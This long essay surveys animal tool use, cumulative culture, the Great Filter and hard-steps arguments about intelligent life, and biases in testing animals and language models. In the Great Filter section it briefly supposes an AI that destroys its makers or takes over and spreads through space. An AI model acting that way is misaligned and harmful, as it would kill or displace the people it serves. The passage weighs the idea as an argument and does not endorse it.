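In January 2026, Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg described what Science News' *This tool-using cow defies expectations for bovine braininess* (2026) calls the first reported tool use in a cow. Veronika, a pet Brown Swiss cow in Austria, occasionally picked up branches to scratch herself, and they tested her with a deck-cleaning broom. Over 70 trials, she consistently gripped the handle with her tongue and moved the broom to scratch different parts of her body, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom*.

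Veronika meets all three definitions fairly easily, since she holds an unattached object and uses it to scratch. She also used the two ends of the broom differently, so Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg describe it as a multipurpose tool, a single object whose different properties serve different functions. According to Scientific American, researchers have consistently documented this kind of tool use in only one other non-human species, the chimpanzee.

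The seventy trials show that a cow can use a tool, and they make the behaviour hard to dismiss as luck. But they all involved the same cow, so they provide little evidence of how many cows use tools. Adding cattle to the list of tool users also barely changes the share of animal genera on it.

Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg doubt that Veronika is unusually gifted. Osuna-Mascaró told Scientific American that they don't regard her as "the Einstein of cows". The magazine also mentions anecdotal reports of tool use by cattle in South Asia. Vetmeduni, a veterinary university that publicised the study, says that most cows don't live to 13, as Veronika has, or get open meadows and a variety of objects to handle. If these conditions explain her tool use, many other cows could have done the same given a similar life.

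Some independent evidence supports this idea. Great apes use tools in more ways in captivity than in the wild. Haslam, in work that Biro and colleagues summarise, suggests this is because captive apes have more free time, more materials, and more contact with individuals who already know how to use tools, including people. If so, a count of tool use in the wild would underestimate what a species can do. But people may then also have influenced what captive animals learn, and Veronika has had close contact with her owner.

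Science Media Centre Spain's *It is demonstrated for the first time that a cow can use tools* (2026) quotes the study's statement that assumptions about cattle intelligence can reflect "gaps in observation" more than real limits on what cattle can do. That seems right, but closer observation won't necessarily reveal great intelligence. Auersperg herself says the study isn't a claim that cows are smarter than people thought.

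### Inherited habits and flexible ones

A digger wasp that pounds earth with a pebble and a chimpanzee that pounds a nut with a stone both use a hammer. The definitions put them in the same category, but they may have learned or inherited the behaviour in very different ways.

Biro and colleagues describe two extremes of tool use. At one extreme, the behaviour seems "hard-wired", and the species usually has no other kind of tool use. At the other, individuals learn the behaviour by themselves or from others, and may use several kinds of tool. Crain and colleagues place the wasp's use of a hammer at the first extreme, calling it apparently instinctive. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* says that flexible tool use seems to need a certain level of cognitive processing and isn't widespread across the animal family tree.

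The argument that tool use makes intelligent life common has a serious problem. The long list of phyla and classes includes every kind of tool use, but the link with intelligence is most plausible for flexible tool use, which is much less common. The intelligence of chimpanzees therefore can't be assumed for every lineage on the list.

Biologists have ways to tell inherited tool use from learned tool use. If young animals all reach each stage of tool use at about the same age, genes probably have some control over it. If they get better with long practice, or use tools only where others do, learning is more likely. Many animals, such as New Caledonian crows, combine the two.

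Betty first bent her wire after her mate had flown off with the hooked tool, according to *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*. Researchers later found that wild crows bend their tools, which made Betty's behaviour look more like a routine. But whether wild crows bend a tool depends partly on its shape. Rutz and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave crows hooked tools with artificially straightened shafts, and five of the birds bent the shafts before using them. Bending also seems to be rarer in some other foraging tasks, such as fishing for larvae. So the routine may be partly inherited and still depend on the tool and the task.

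Rutz and colleagues say that these crows' thinking about tools is far from simple, and that genes, individual learning and social learning all contribute to it. The bending may therefore involve both instinct and intelligence.

Results from children make Betty's achievement even harder to interpret. When researchers gave children a similar task, those up to the age of five failed, and most didn't succeed until they were eight. If bending a hook were a good test of general intelligence, Betty would be more intelligent than a five-year-old. More likely, she had a bending routine that the children lacked.

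In another set of experiments, Chappell and co-authors gave children aged four to seven a new problem that they could solve by altering a tool. Talking them through it, letting them explore the materials and giving them more time did not help, but showing them how to alter the tool did. Inventing a tool therefore seems to be a fairly specific skill, and an animal or child that lacks it may be clever in many other ways.

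### Do tools deserve more credit than nests?

Hansell and Ruxton argued that tool use belongs with the rest of animal construction. According to Crain and colleagues, Hansell and Ruxton see no clear line between using a tool and building a nest. A bird that weaves a nest selects, carries and positions objects. Definitions of tool use exclude nest building because a nest stays in place, which has nothing to do with how much the bird had to think.

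Some nests do jobs that people would expect of tools. European starlings build with plants whose vapours act as pesticides, and plain-fronted thornbirds add thorny twigs that deter predators. Crain and colleagues list these among behaviours that meet several of the usual criteria for tool use but that biologists don't consistently count as tool use. Beck himself accepted that tool use "dovetails imperceptibly" with other behaviour.

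A crow would deserve more credit than a nest-builder if it understood how its stick works or prepared it in advance. Researchers would have to show that the crow does these things, and they could test nest-builders for the same abilities. If a bird chose different twigs when an experimenter changed the shape of its nest site, that would be as interesting as a crow choosing a different stick, regardless of which object counts as a tool.

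*Animal tool-use* (2010) gives a better reason to study tools. It argues that they offer a "powerful window" into animal minds and can help people learn which abilities they share with other animals. An experimenter can give an animal a stick that is too short, or a hook facing the wrong way, and see what it does. The paper accepts that interest in tools can seem arbitrary and centred on humans, and that complex behaviour like nest building need not involve much thought. Its argument supports experiments with tools, but gives little support to simply counting the species that use them.

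Treating tool use as the sign of intelligence is somewhat awkward for supporters of the broad view, who object to judging animals by their likeness to people. Tools stand out among the things animals build and do largely because people depend on them. The definitions of tool use also partly reflect human bodies, since holding an object is much easier for an animal with hands. Anyone who judges intelligence by tool use is therefore applying a human standard, and will underrate starlings, whose nests don't count as tools, and wrasses, which have no paws to hold objects with.

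### Comparing tool users with their relatives

Hunt and colleagues say that the range of species that use tools rules out any simple link with cognitive ability, since it includes insects, fish and marine invertebrates. Beck said much the same in 1980. This is consistent with the evidence linking tool use to larger brains within birds and within primates, because a link can hold among birds but fail between birds and wasps. That evidence doesn't show whether intelligence leads to tool use, tool use leads to intelligence, or something else, such as a difficult diet, favours both.

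A comparison between close relatives is more informative, because they have similar bodies and a recent common ancestor. Woodpecker finches use tools to get food, while many other finches don't. If tool use requires or produces special intelligence, woodpecker finches should do better on other problems. Hunt and colleagues cite a 2011 study of woodpecker finches by Teschke and co-authors, whose title reports "no evidence for cognitive adaptive specializations". This goes against that prediction, though it is only one study, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

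Rooks, which belong to the crow family, provide similar evidence. Researchers have never seen them use tools to forage in the wild, even though rooks often live near people. Yet captive rooks have bent wire into hooks. Rutz and colleagues consider this the most convincing case of an animal making hooks spontaneously, because rooks are less likely than New Caledonian crows to bend materials out of habit. They add that researchers still need to check whether rooks bend materials when they build nests. If they don't, a bird can have much of the ability that made Betty famous without naturally using tools.

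The argument from tools would be stronger if more comparisons of this kind favoured the tool users, particularly on tasks that don't involve tools, and in several families that began using tools independently. It would also be stronger if animals other than birds and mammals were found to adjust their tools when a task changes. One digger wasp that switched to a different object when its usual pebble didn't work would be better evidence than a hundred more wasps using pebbles. The argument would be weaker if most of the distant lineages on the list each had a single fixed form of tool use, or if relatives that never use tools kept doing just as well in these comparisons.

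Researchers could also give brooms to a few hundred cows that live much as Veronika does. If many of them worked out how to scratch themselves with them, the rarity of tool use would be weak evidence that the abilities behind it are rare. If hardly any did, Veronika would be unusual.

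## What separates animal tool use from human technology, and what that implies about life elsewhere

Veronika the cow can scratch herself with a broom, but humans invented the broom. Like the Boeing 747, a modern broom depends on the work of many people, each building on what others already knew how to do. No one has seen animal tool use build up to anything like this extent. What animal tool use implies about life elsewhere depends on how hard it was for evolution to produce that difference.

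### Toddlers and apes

People might have better technology than apes because they are more intelligent in every way. If so, even young children should do better than apes on most kinds of test. In 2007 Herrmann and co-authors checked this by giving the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half.

The 16 tasks covered both the physical and the social world. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, no one in comparative psychology had tested a larger sample of great apes. The children did better than both ape species on most of the social tasks but not on the physical ones. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the chimpanzees, whose average age was ten, had very similar results to the children on the physical tasks. Herrmann and co-authors concluded that their results did not support the idea that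 people are ahead because of greater general intelligence.

The comparison shows that children surpass apes in social skills before they surpass them in understanding objects. These social skills include sharing attention, cooperating, and working out what someone else is thinking, all of which help a child learn from other people. Because the comparison is between toddlers and much older apes, it doesn't show that adult humans understand objects no better than chimpanzees do.

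Later results suggest that the tests are less informative about tool use than they seemed. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012), Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave the tests to 18 long-tailed macaques and olive baboons, and were surprised to find that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of apes. Ravens also did about as well as apes on similar tests. These species may be that similar, or the tasks may be too coarse to separate them. Either way, the scores can't explain why chimpanzees use tools so much more than baboons do.

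### Culture that accumulates

Many animals have culture in the sense that they learn habits from one another. Chimpanzee groups differ in how they use tools, and songbirds have regional dialects. *Cumulative culture* also requires later learners to improve on what they inherit. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes this as a "ratchet effect", because each improvement becomes the starting point for the next. Eventually a group can do things that none of its members could have invented alone.

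Researchers have imitated the process in the laboratory. One person makes a paper aeroplane, a basket or a stone hand-axe, the next person learns from that attempt and makes another, and the researchers check whether the results improve along the chain. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that improvement is more likely when people can teach or talk to each other. Designs can improve even if nobody understands why a change works, as long as people copy the more successful versions.

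This fits the results with toddlers quite well. A species might develop technology because its members are good at learning from each other, even if each is only moderately good at understanding objects. The laboratory evidence is limited, though, because everyone in the chains had grown up in a human culture and already knew how to learn from other people.

It is less clear whether any other species has cumulative culture. In a review, Dean and co-authors define it as changes over repeated rounds of learning that make a habit more complex or more efficient. They consider human culture clearly cumulative and the evidence for chimpanzees, capuchins, macaques and crows inconclusive. *Complexity and technological evolution* objects that the two historical studies they rely on don't show that human technology became more complex. One counted outstanding contributions to academic fields. The other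 showed that inventions such as the transistor built on earlier ones, but an invention can do that and still be simpler than the one it builds on.

By Dean and co-authors' definition, a crow population that improved its hooks twice and then stopped for a million years would have cumulative culture, but it would still be far from building a radio. The more important difference may be that human culture is open-ended, in that people keep finding new things to improve and use what they learned from one kind of tool to make another. If so, discovering cumulative culture in crows would not do much to narrow the gap between their tool use and human technology.

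Accumulating knowledge is so useful that it is strange more species don't do it. One possible reason is the effort of learning. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* models how each new generation has to put more effort into learning a body of knowledge as it becomes more complex. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes work by Denton and co-authors suggesting that a species has to get past several barriers before its culture can accumulate. If so, a species could be past most of them and still have little accumulated culture.

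### The Great Filter

Robin Hanson thinks the difficulty of steps like this one has consequences for the human future. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, starts from the observation that space looks dead. He expects that some descendants of any advanced civilization would spread to other stars, because it takes only a few willing colonists, and that they would visibly change the places they reached. Yet nobody has seen signs of this around any of the billion trillion stars in the visible universe. So there must be a Great Filter, which stops almost all dead matter from ever getting that far. Hanson lists nine steps on the way, and says the list is incomplete:

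1. the right star system
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multi-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where humans are now
9. a colonization explosion

At least one of these steps must be much harder than it looks. If the hard ones are in the past, humans have already been lucky and may have a long future. If the past steps were all easy, the difficulty must lie ahead, and something probably stops civilizations like ours from reaching the stars. Hanson would therefore regard signals from aliens as bad news, and he thinks finding life that arose independently on Mars would be worrying too, because either would make some past steps look easier.

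Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. This is a good answer to anyone who expected a radio message by now, but a weaker one to Hanson, who relies mainly on the absence of visible engineering. If colonists had rebuilt whole galaxies, their work would be much harder to miss than a radio message.

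A filter in the future would also not be direct evidence of danger from AI. In *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, Stuart Armstrong says that AI is "certainly not a great filter", since an AI that replaced its makers would probably spread through space as well. "Certainly" seems too strong, because an AI could destroy its makers and then break down. But a takeover by an expanding AI would not explain why we see no signs of intelligence elsewhere.

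### Which tool use evolved once

Hanson reports that many biologists expect a large filter between dead matter and people. They note that substantial tool use of the human kind has evolved only once and may well have been an unlikely accident. This is consistent with the evidence that many lineages came to use tools separately, because that evidence concerns animal tool use in general. Chimpanzees arguably count as "tool-using animals with big brains", as do New Caledonian crows if brain size is measured relative to body size, but neither has come close to Hanson's eighth step.

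Supporters of the broad view can therefore use animal tools to argue that step seven was fairly easy, but they can't make the same argument about step eight, because no other known species has taken it. Even if life that uses tools as crows do is common in the universe, life that builds telescopes may be rare.

### Five locks in an hour

It is tempting to judge how hard a step was by how long it took. Hanson shows why this can fail with an example about picking locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error. The locks have between one and five dials, with ten numbers on each, so each lock takes ten times as long on average as the one before. Almost every attempt fails, and only about one in 10,000 succeeds. Hanson then looks only at the successful attempts:

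| Lock | Usual average time | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

On average, there are also about 14 minutes left at the end.

In successful attempts, the four-dial and five-dial locks take the same time to open, although the five-dial lock is ten times harder. If a lock that usually takes 10 hours opens within the hour, it is almost as likely to open in the last minute as in the first, and the same is true of a lock that usually takes 100 hours. Making a lock harder reduces the number of successes but hardly changes when they happen. If the last lock had six dials, success would be about ten times rarer, but the successful attempts would look much the same.

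People can observe only a history in which their ancestors succeeded, since they would not exist otherwise. So a step that took 500 million years may usually take 5 billion years or 5 trillion. Timing is still useful evidence, because easy steps happen quickly and several hard steps are unlikely to happen close together.

Hanson applies this to the fossil record and estimates that there were seven to nine hard biological steps, a typical one taking about 300 million years. He thinks human ancestors passed at most one in the last 100 million years, and suggests that such a step might have required large brains and good hands to appear in the same animal. Language is another candidate. Large brains alone are a poor candidate, because brains have grown fairly steadily relative to body size in both mammals and birds since the dinosaurs died out.

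### Armstrong's octopus and dolphin

Armstrong looks for evidence about these steps in animals only distantly related to people. Great apes are too closely related to be much help. Dolphins are more useful because their last common ancestor with people seems to have been a small mammal that lived alongside the dinosaurs, so they probably became intelligent separately.

Octopuses are even more distantly related to people. The last ancestor the two share was probably less than a centimetre long and had the simplest possible brain. One lineage got from there to the intelligence of an octopus, and Armstrong infers that this can't be extremely hard. Another got from the small mammal to the intelligence of a dolphin, and he infers that this wasn't extremely hard either. If the small mammal was less intelligent than a modern octopus, as he assumes, the two stretches together cover the whole distance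 from a tiny animal with almost no brain to a dolphin.

Octopus intelligence partly avoids the problem that only intelligent observers can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve. Humans could have asked that question even if octopuses were no more intelligent than clams. If reaching the level of an octopus took a one-in-a-billion accident, humans would probably find that only their own lineage had done it. Octopuses got there separately, which is evidence that no such accident was necessary.

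Armstrong concludes that the Great Filter is unlikely to lie between the tiny ancestor and the dolphin. He guesses that it comes before the evolution of a central nervous system. His argument doesn't cover the step from dolphin-level to human-level intelligence, where there is no second lineage to look at.

### How independent the lineages are

Octopuses, dolphins and people all evolved on the same planet. Commenters on the essay point out that Earth may be unusually good for evolving brains, with a stable climate, a steady sun and no nearby exploding stars. In that case, several lineages could become intelligent here even if almost none did elsewhere. Observers would tend to find themselves on such a planet, so Armstrong's argument avoids this selection effect for lineages but not for planets.

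The lineages may also have affected each other. Octopuses hunt some animals and hide from others, so cleverer predators or prey could have made a better brain more useful to an octopus. If brains evolved partly in response to other brains, two intelligent lineages would be weaker evidence than if each had evolved intelligence independently. They would still be some evidence, because something had to start the process, and many animals that live among clever predators have stayed simple.

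Armstrong admits that he treats intelligence as something like a single scale, though an octopus may be good at solving problems but poor at social life. He replies that the argument could be repeated with social insects. But showing that problem-solving evolved in one lineage and social life in another doesn't show that both are likely to evolve in the same lineage, and cumulative culture seems to need both. Octopuses are mostly solitary and die soon after mating, so they have little chance to teach their young.

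Dolphins are social but have no hands. The commenters argued about whether even human engineers could build a civilization if they had dolphins' bodies. One imagined tying a stone axehead to a dolphin's tail with kelp and having other dolphins splash it with water while it cut down a tree. Another replied that early technology depends on using each tool to make a better one, and that dolphins could not start this process. Metalworking also needs fire, which does not burn under water.

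The optimists can fairly say that failing to think of a method doesn't prove there isn't one. But the thought experiment gives dolphins far more help than evolution would. Real dolphins wouldn't start out knowing chemistry, and each small invention would have to be useful to the animals that made it. Armstrong's argument is therefore good evidence that a fair amount of intelligence can evolve more than once on a planet like Earth, but weak evidence that technology can.

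### How much the tool-use step matters

A simple calculation shows how much evidence about tools should change someone's view of the future. If the whole filter is a single step, and there are 12 equally likely candidates, ten behind us and two ahead, the chance that it is ahead is 2/12, or 16.7%.

Suppose new evidence about animals makes it ten times less likely that the tool-use step is the filter. Its weight falls from 1 to 0.1, and the others stay the same. The chance that the filter is ahead becomes 2 / (9 + 0.1 + 2), or 18.0%. This is only slightly bad news, because nine other past steps could still be the filter.

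The result depends on how much weight the tool-use step had at the start. If it had half of the total weight and the chance of a future filter still started at 16.7%, the same evidence would raise that chance to about 30%. Someone who agrees with the biologists Hanson mentions should therefore care more about animal intelligence than someone who suspects that the origin of life is the filter.

Hanson also considers a filter spread over many steps. Eleven steps with a 1% chance each would be enough to explain why we see no civilizations elsewhere. If one of them turned out to be easy, the other ten would each need a chance of about 0.6% to have the same combined effect, so humanity's chance of getting through the last step would fall from 1% to about 0.6%. Again, learning that one past step was easy makes the outlook only a little worse, because it was already poor.

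### Whether there were hard steps at all

The physicist Brandon Carter gave the original argument for hard steps in 1983. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening sun will probably make the planet unfit for complex life in about another billion. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* explains that this is puzzling because evolution and the ageing of stars are different processes, with no obvious reason to take similar amounts of time.

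Carter thought the best explanation for why people appeared late in Earth's history was that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than stars take to age. Most planets would then run out of time, and the few where intelligence did evolve would tend to get it fairly late. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, people would probably have appeared early. A *hard step* is an evolutionary step that would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable.

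Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, turned the argument into a calculation. Their fullest version has four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and human intelligence with language. To assume almost nothing about how long each step usually takes, they gave equal probability to every order of magnitude from a few minutes to ten billion billion years, then updated those probabilities using the dates when the steps happened.

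Before the update, they assigned an 18% probability to rates that would give intelligent life more than a 1% chance of evolving in the time available. Afterwards, they assigned only 0.03% to those rates and about 89% to rates that made the chance less than 1 in 10^24, which is roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started with. The dates are strong evidence against very fast steps, but once the average waiting time is long enough, they fit a longer one equally well. The dates therefore can't be used to distinguish a rare step from an almost impossible one, and the extreme figures come partly from allowing such long waiting times at the outset. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this. They calculate that to assign a 50% probability to intelligent life having more than a 10% chance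 of arising, they would have to rule out average waiting times above about 4 billion years for every step. They think nobody knows enough to do so, which seems right, but nobody has good evidence for waiting times of billions of billions of years either.

The calculation also treats human existence as no evidence about how common intelligence is. Some philosophers disagree and think people should expect to live in a universe with many observers, because such a universe has more observers a person could be. If these philosophers are right, the result could reverse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that this principle would also make it hard to reject bizarre theories that involve enough observers.

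Mills and colleagues argue that Earth has been suitable for human life for only the last 9% of its history. They estimate that humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and that open fires need about 88%. The air did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago. On this view, people appeared late because they needed conditions that took most of Earth's history to develop, and their evolution need not have been improbable.

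This is a strong objection to Carter, who gave no good reason why intelligence would be delayed. It is weaker against Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who tried a version in which the last two steps had to wait for suitable conditions. Faster steps then looked more likely, but they still gave a probability of over 60% to intelligent life having less than a 1 in 10^12 chance. Mills and colleagues also accept that more oxygen removes an obstacle but doesn't explain what evolved afterwards. Their account makes the late arrival of people less surprising, but it doesn't show that technology was likely once there was enough oxygen to light a fire.

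They also question whether a step that seems to have happened once was improbable. Other lineages may have taken the same step and then died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Or the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from following, by occupying their niche or changing the environment. Humans might have done this to Neanderthals and other close relatives, although researchers still argue about whether humans caused their extinction.

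Competition from humans could explain why no other species has technology now, but not why none developed it during the hundreds of millions of years when animals had enough oxygen and no human competitors. Mills and colleagues reply that the traces of an ancient industrial civilization might be gone or hard to recognise. This possibility is a reason to be uncertain, but it isn't evidence that such a civilization existed.

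Mills and colleagues, like Dornhaus, doubt that any single mental ability is unique to humans. But this doesn't show that the full combination of abilities is easy to evolve, just as finding wheels and engines separately wouldn't show that cars are easy to invent. Multicellular life seems to have evolved more than 40 times, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that it is not extremely rare. By the same test, animal tool use is not a hard step, but human technology may still be one because it has only one known origin.

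Mills and colleagues have shown that Carter's coincidence has another reasonable explanation, though they do not claim to have proved that there are no hard steps. The calculation by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues should therefore not persuade anyone that humans are almost certainly alone. It still shows how little the existence of humans proves about the odds of intelligent life evolving.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two approaches by keeping the hard steps but allowing for long delays after them, such as the time photosynthesis took to fill the air with oxygen. This reduces his estimate from between three and six hard steps to two or three. Two of his main candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells, both much older than any tool-using animal.

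Telescopes could also test Watson's version fairly soon. He predicts that they may find planets with air like that of the early Earth, when there was life but almost no oxygen, but probably won't find any with air like today's. If astronomers found many oxygen-rich planets with signs of life, photosynthesis would look much easier to evolve than he thinks. By Hanson's reasoning, that would be bad news for humanity.

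## How human expectations distort tests of animals and machines

Arguments about octopuses, dolphins and the Great Filter assume that people can tell roughly how intelligent another species is. The evidence comes mostly from tests that people design and interpret, and their expectations can distort the results. Testers may wrongly find a humanlike mind because they expect one, or miss an ability because they look for it only in its human form. Both problems also affect tests of AI.

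### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse named Clever Hans that seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked Hans to add two and three, he tapped his hoof five times. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Hans could answer strangers even when von Osten was away.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst solved the puzzle by changing who knew the answer. In one test, two people each whispered a number to the horse, so neither knew the sum. Hans was then nearly always wrong. He also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and raised their heads slightly, and he stopped. They didn't know they were making these movements. Pfungst then played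 the part of the horse and could often tell what number a person was thinking of by watching for the same movements.

Hans was very good at reading people, but nobody had been testing him for that.

In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one would be enough, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. Morgan's terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. He had watched it learn this by pushing its head through the railings in one place after another until it happened to lift the latch, and the dog took weeks to do it smoothly. A visitor who had not seen it learn might have thought that it understood latches.

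Morgan's canon relies on a ranking of abilities from lower to higher, which people tend to base on themselves. It also favours explanations that use lower abilities, but these are not always likelier, since an animal might need dozens of separate habits to do what a little understanding would achieve. Morgan later added that a higher ability is an acceptable explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

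### Three names for seeing too little

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word *anthropodenial* for blindness to the humanlike traits of animals, or to the animal-like traits of people. He argued that if closely related species behave alike, the mental processes behind the behaviour are probably alike too. Otherwise evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour in two ways. His argument is strong for chimpanzees but much weaker for crows and octopuses, which are only distantly related to people.

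In 2014 the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss introduced the term *anthropectomy*, from the Greek for cutting out the human, to mean denying an animal a human trait without good reason. This mistake can easily follow from the way scientists test hypotheses. A researcher usually starts by assuming that the animal lacks the ability, and drops the assumption only if the results are clearly better than chance. Suppose that 50 out of 100 species have some ability, and that a test detects it 60% of the time and never gives a false positive. Then 70 species will fail the test, and a researcher who writes that they "cannot" do it will be wrong about 20 of them.

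*Anthropofabulation*, a term from the philosopher Cameron Buckner, means judging animals against an inflated picture of human ability. Someone may ask whether Betty the crow really understood why a hook works, and assume that people do. Yet young children struggle to make hooks, and many adults who use a zip every day can't explain how it works. The researcher has to test people too, because a more sensitive test of crows would not correct this mistake.

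It is hard to say whether people overestimate animals more often than they underestimate them. The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry thinks humans are systematically inclined towards anthropomorphism. This seems right for dogs and chimpanzees but less so for fish, which live out of sight and are hard to relate to. Being more sceptical about all animals, or more generous, would therefore make the errors about some of them worse.

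### The elephant that moved a box

Elephants have large brains and complex social lives, so researchers were surprised when the animals did poorly on problems that chimpanzees can solve. In Wolfgang Köhler's experiments, chimpanzees used sticks and boxes to get bananas that hung out of reach. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder, Galloway and colleagues gave similar problems to three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington.

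Researchers first put fruit outside the bars of the elephants' enclosure and gave the elephants bamboo sticks. None used a stick to reach for the fruit, although they handled the sticks well enough to scratch themselves, hit the walls and pry at the doors. A tester who stopped there might have concluded that elephants can't see how a stick would help.

Foerder and colleagues then hung a branch with fruit on it from a cable in the yard, and left out sticks and something to stand on. For Kandula, a seven-year-old male, this was a plastic cube. For six sessions he never moved it towards the food. In the seventh, he rolled it under the branch, put his front feet on it and reached up with his trunk. The next day he used the cube nine times, once to reach blossom on a tree. He later fetched it from a passageway where he couldn't see it when he entered the yard. When the experimenters took it away,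 he stood on a tractor tyre or a large ball instead.

The stick was a poor test because an elephant's trunk is a nose as well as a hand, with a tip about as sensitive as a human fingertip. To hold a stick, an elephant curls the tip backwards and may close it, which stops the elephant from smelling or feeling the food. The cube brought Kandula closer to the food and left his trunk free. Foerder and colleagues add that an extensive review of elephant tool use contained only one case of an elephant getting food with a tool held in its trunk, although elephants often use tools to care for their skin.

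This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. It also doesn't explain why the two females, over 28 sessions, never moved the aluminium tub they could have stood on. Staff had seen one of them move objects and stand on them when she was younger, so her failure is poor evidence that she couldn't do it. Like Veronika the cow, Kandula is only one animal, so we can learn little from his success about how many others would do the same.

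Foerder and colleagues also call his solution "insightful", which may give him too much credit. Kandula's trainers had taught him to stand on a tub, and he had pushed objects around before, so he may have combined two old habits. *The irreconcilability of insight*, a review, collects the definitions animal researchers have used. One study describes insight as the spontaneous connection of behaviours the animal had already learned. That definition fits Kandula well, but it is less impressive than the "aha" moment the word suggests. Foerder and colleagues accept that nobody knows what mental process was involved.

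Smell could matter in other tests of elephants too. Plotnik, Pokorny and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Cues Given by Humans Are Not Sufficient for Asian Elephants*, found that elephants needed more than visual cues from people to find hidden food. Elephants may not understand such cues, or they may just prefer to search by smell.

### Two kinds of bias in tests of language models

According to Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, researchers make similar mistakes with language models. *Anthropocentric bias* means missing or dismissing an ability because a system doesn't show or achieve it in a human way. Millière and Rathkopf name two kinds, "auxiliary oversight" and "mechanistic chauvinism".

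Auxiliary oversight is treating a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, when some other feature of the test may have caused the failure. Such a feature is an *auxiliary factor*, and the elephant's stick is a good example. For language models, Millière and Rathkopf discuss three:

- Task demands are parts of a task that have nothing to do with the ability being tested, such as interpreting a complicated question.
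- Computational limits can stop a model from solving a problem if it has to answer at once, because it does only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. It may succeed if it can write out the steps.
- Mechanistic interference happens when one process inside the model would give the right answer but another process overrides it.

Linguists have long made allowances for people by distinguishing competence (knowledge of a language) from performance (the use of that knowledge). Someone who loses track of a very long sentence may know the grammar but run out of memory. Millière (2024) describes in *Language Models as Models of Language* how critics have used this distinction to dismiss language models. He thinks the dismissal may be premature.

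Young children often fail a test because they misunderstand the question or can't hold all of it in mind. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank examined whether task demands like these affect weaker language models more than stronger ones. They tested several abilities, each in a more demanding and a less demanding way, in 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training).

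A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so the less demanding method of testing grammar is to check whether the model gives "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The more demanding method is to show the model both sentences and ask which is more grammatical, 1 or 2.

One test of reasoning uses a puzzle in which a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The right answer for the price of the coat is $1.50, and the tempting wrong answer is $3. The more demanding version of the test requires the model to write the answer, while the other only requires it to give $1.50 a higher probability than $3.

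Models generally did better with the less demanding methods, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier. But in the Pythia family of models, the gap hardly changed with size on three of the four kinds of test, and on the price puzzles the trend was not statistically significant.

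Guessing may explain part of the gap. A model that guesses at random will be right about half the time when choosing between $1.50 and $3, but almost never when it has to write a number. On these puzzles the small models slightly favoured the right answer over the tempting one, but they favoured odd answers much more, which looks more like guessing than hidden skill. The grammar test is better evidence because guessing would score 50% with either method.

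Some of the test material was also public before the models were trained. Hu and Frank think this matters little because they are interested in the difference between two methods, not the scores themselves. Their reasoning is mostly fair, although a model that had memorised a passage would probably be better at continuing it than at answering a question about it.

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about language models' grammar by using different methods. In 2023 Dentella and co-authors asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical, and reported low accuracy. Hu and co-authors then compared the probabilities that models assigned to pairs of sentences based on the same materials, and found knowledge that the direct questions had not revealed. Critics replied that it is dangerous to infer a model's overall ability from success at one task, but it is equally dangerous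 to infer it from failure. Part of the disagreement is about what it means to know grammar. Answering the question is an auxiliary demand if knowing grammar means telling good sentences from bad ones in use, but it is part of what the test should measure if knowing grammar includes judging a sentence when asked, as a copy editor must.

Mechanistic chauvinism is dismissing a model's success because the model works differently from a person. In 2023 Neel Nanda and co-authors found that a small neural network had learned to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, by treating them as rotations. Children don't learn to add this way, but the network correctly answered sums that were not in its training data, so it would be strange to say it couldn't add.

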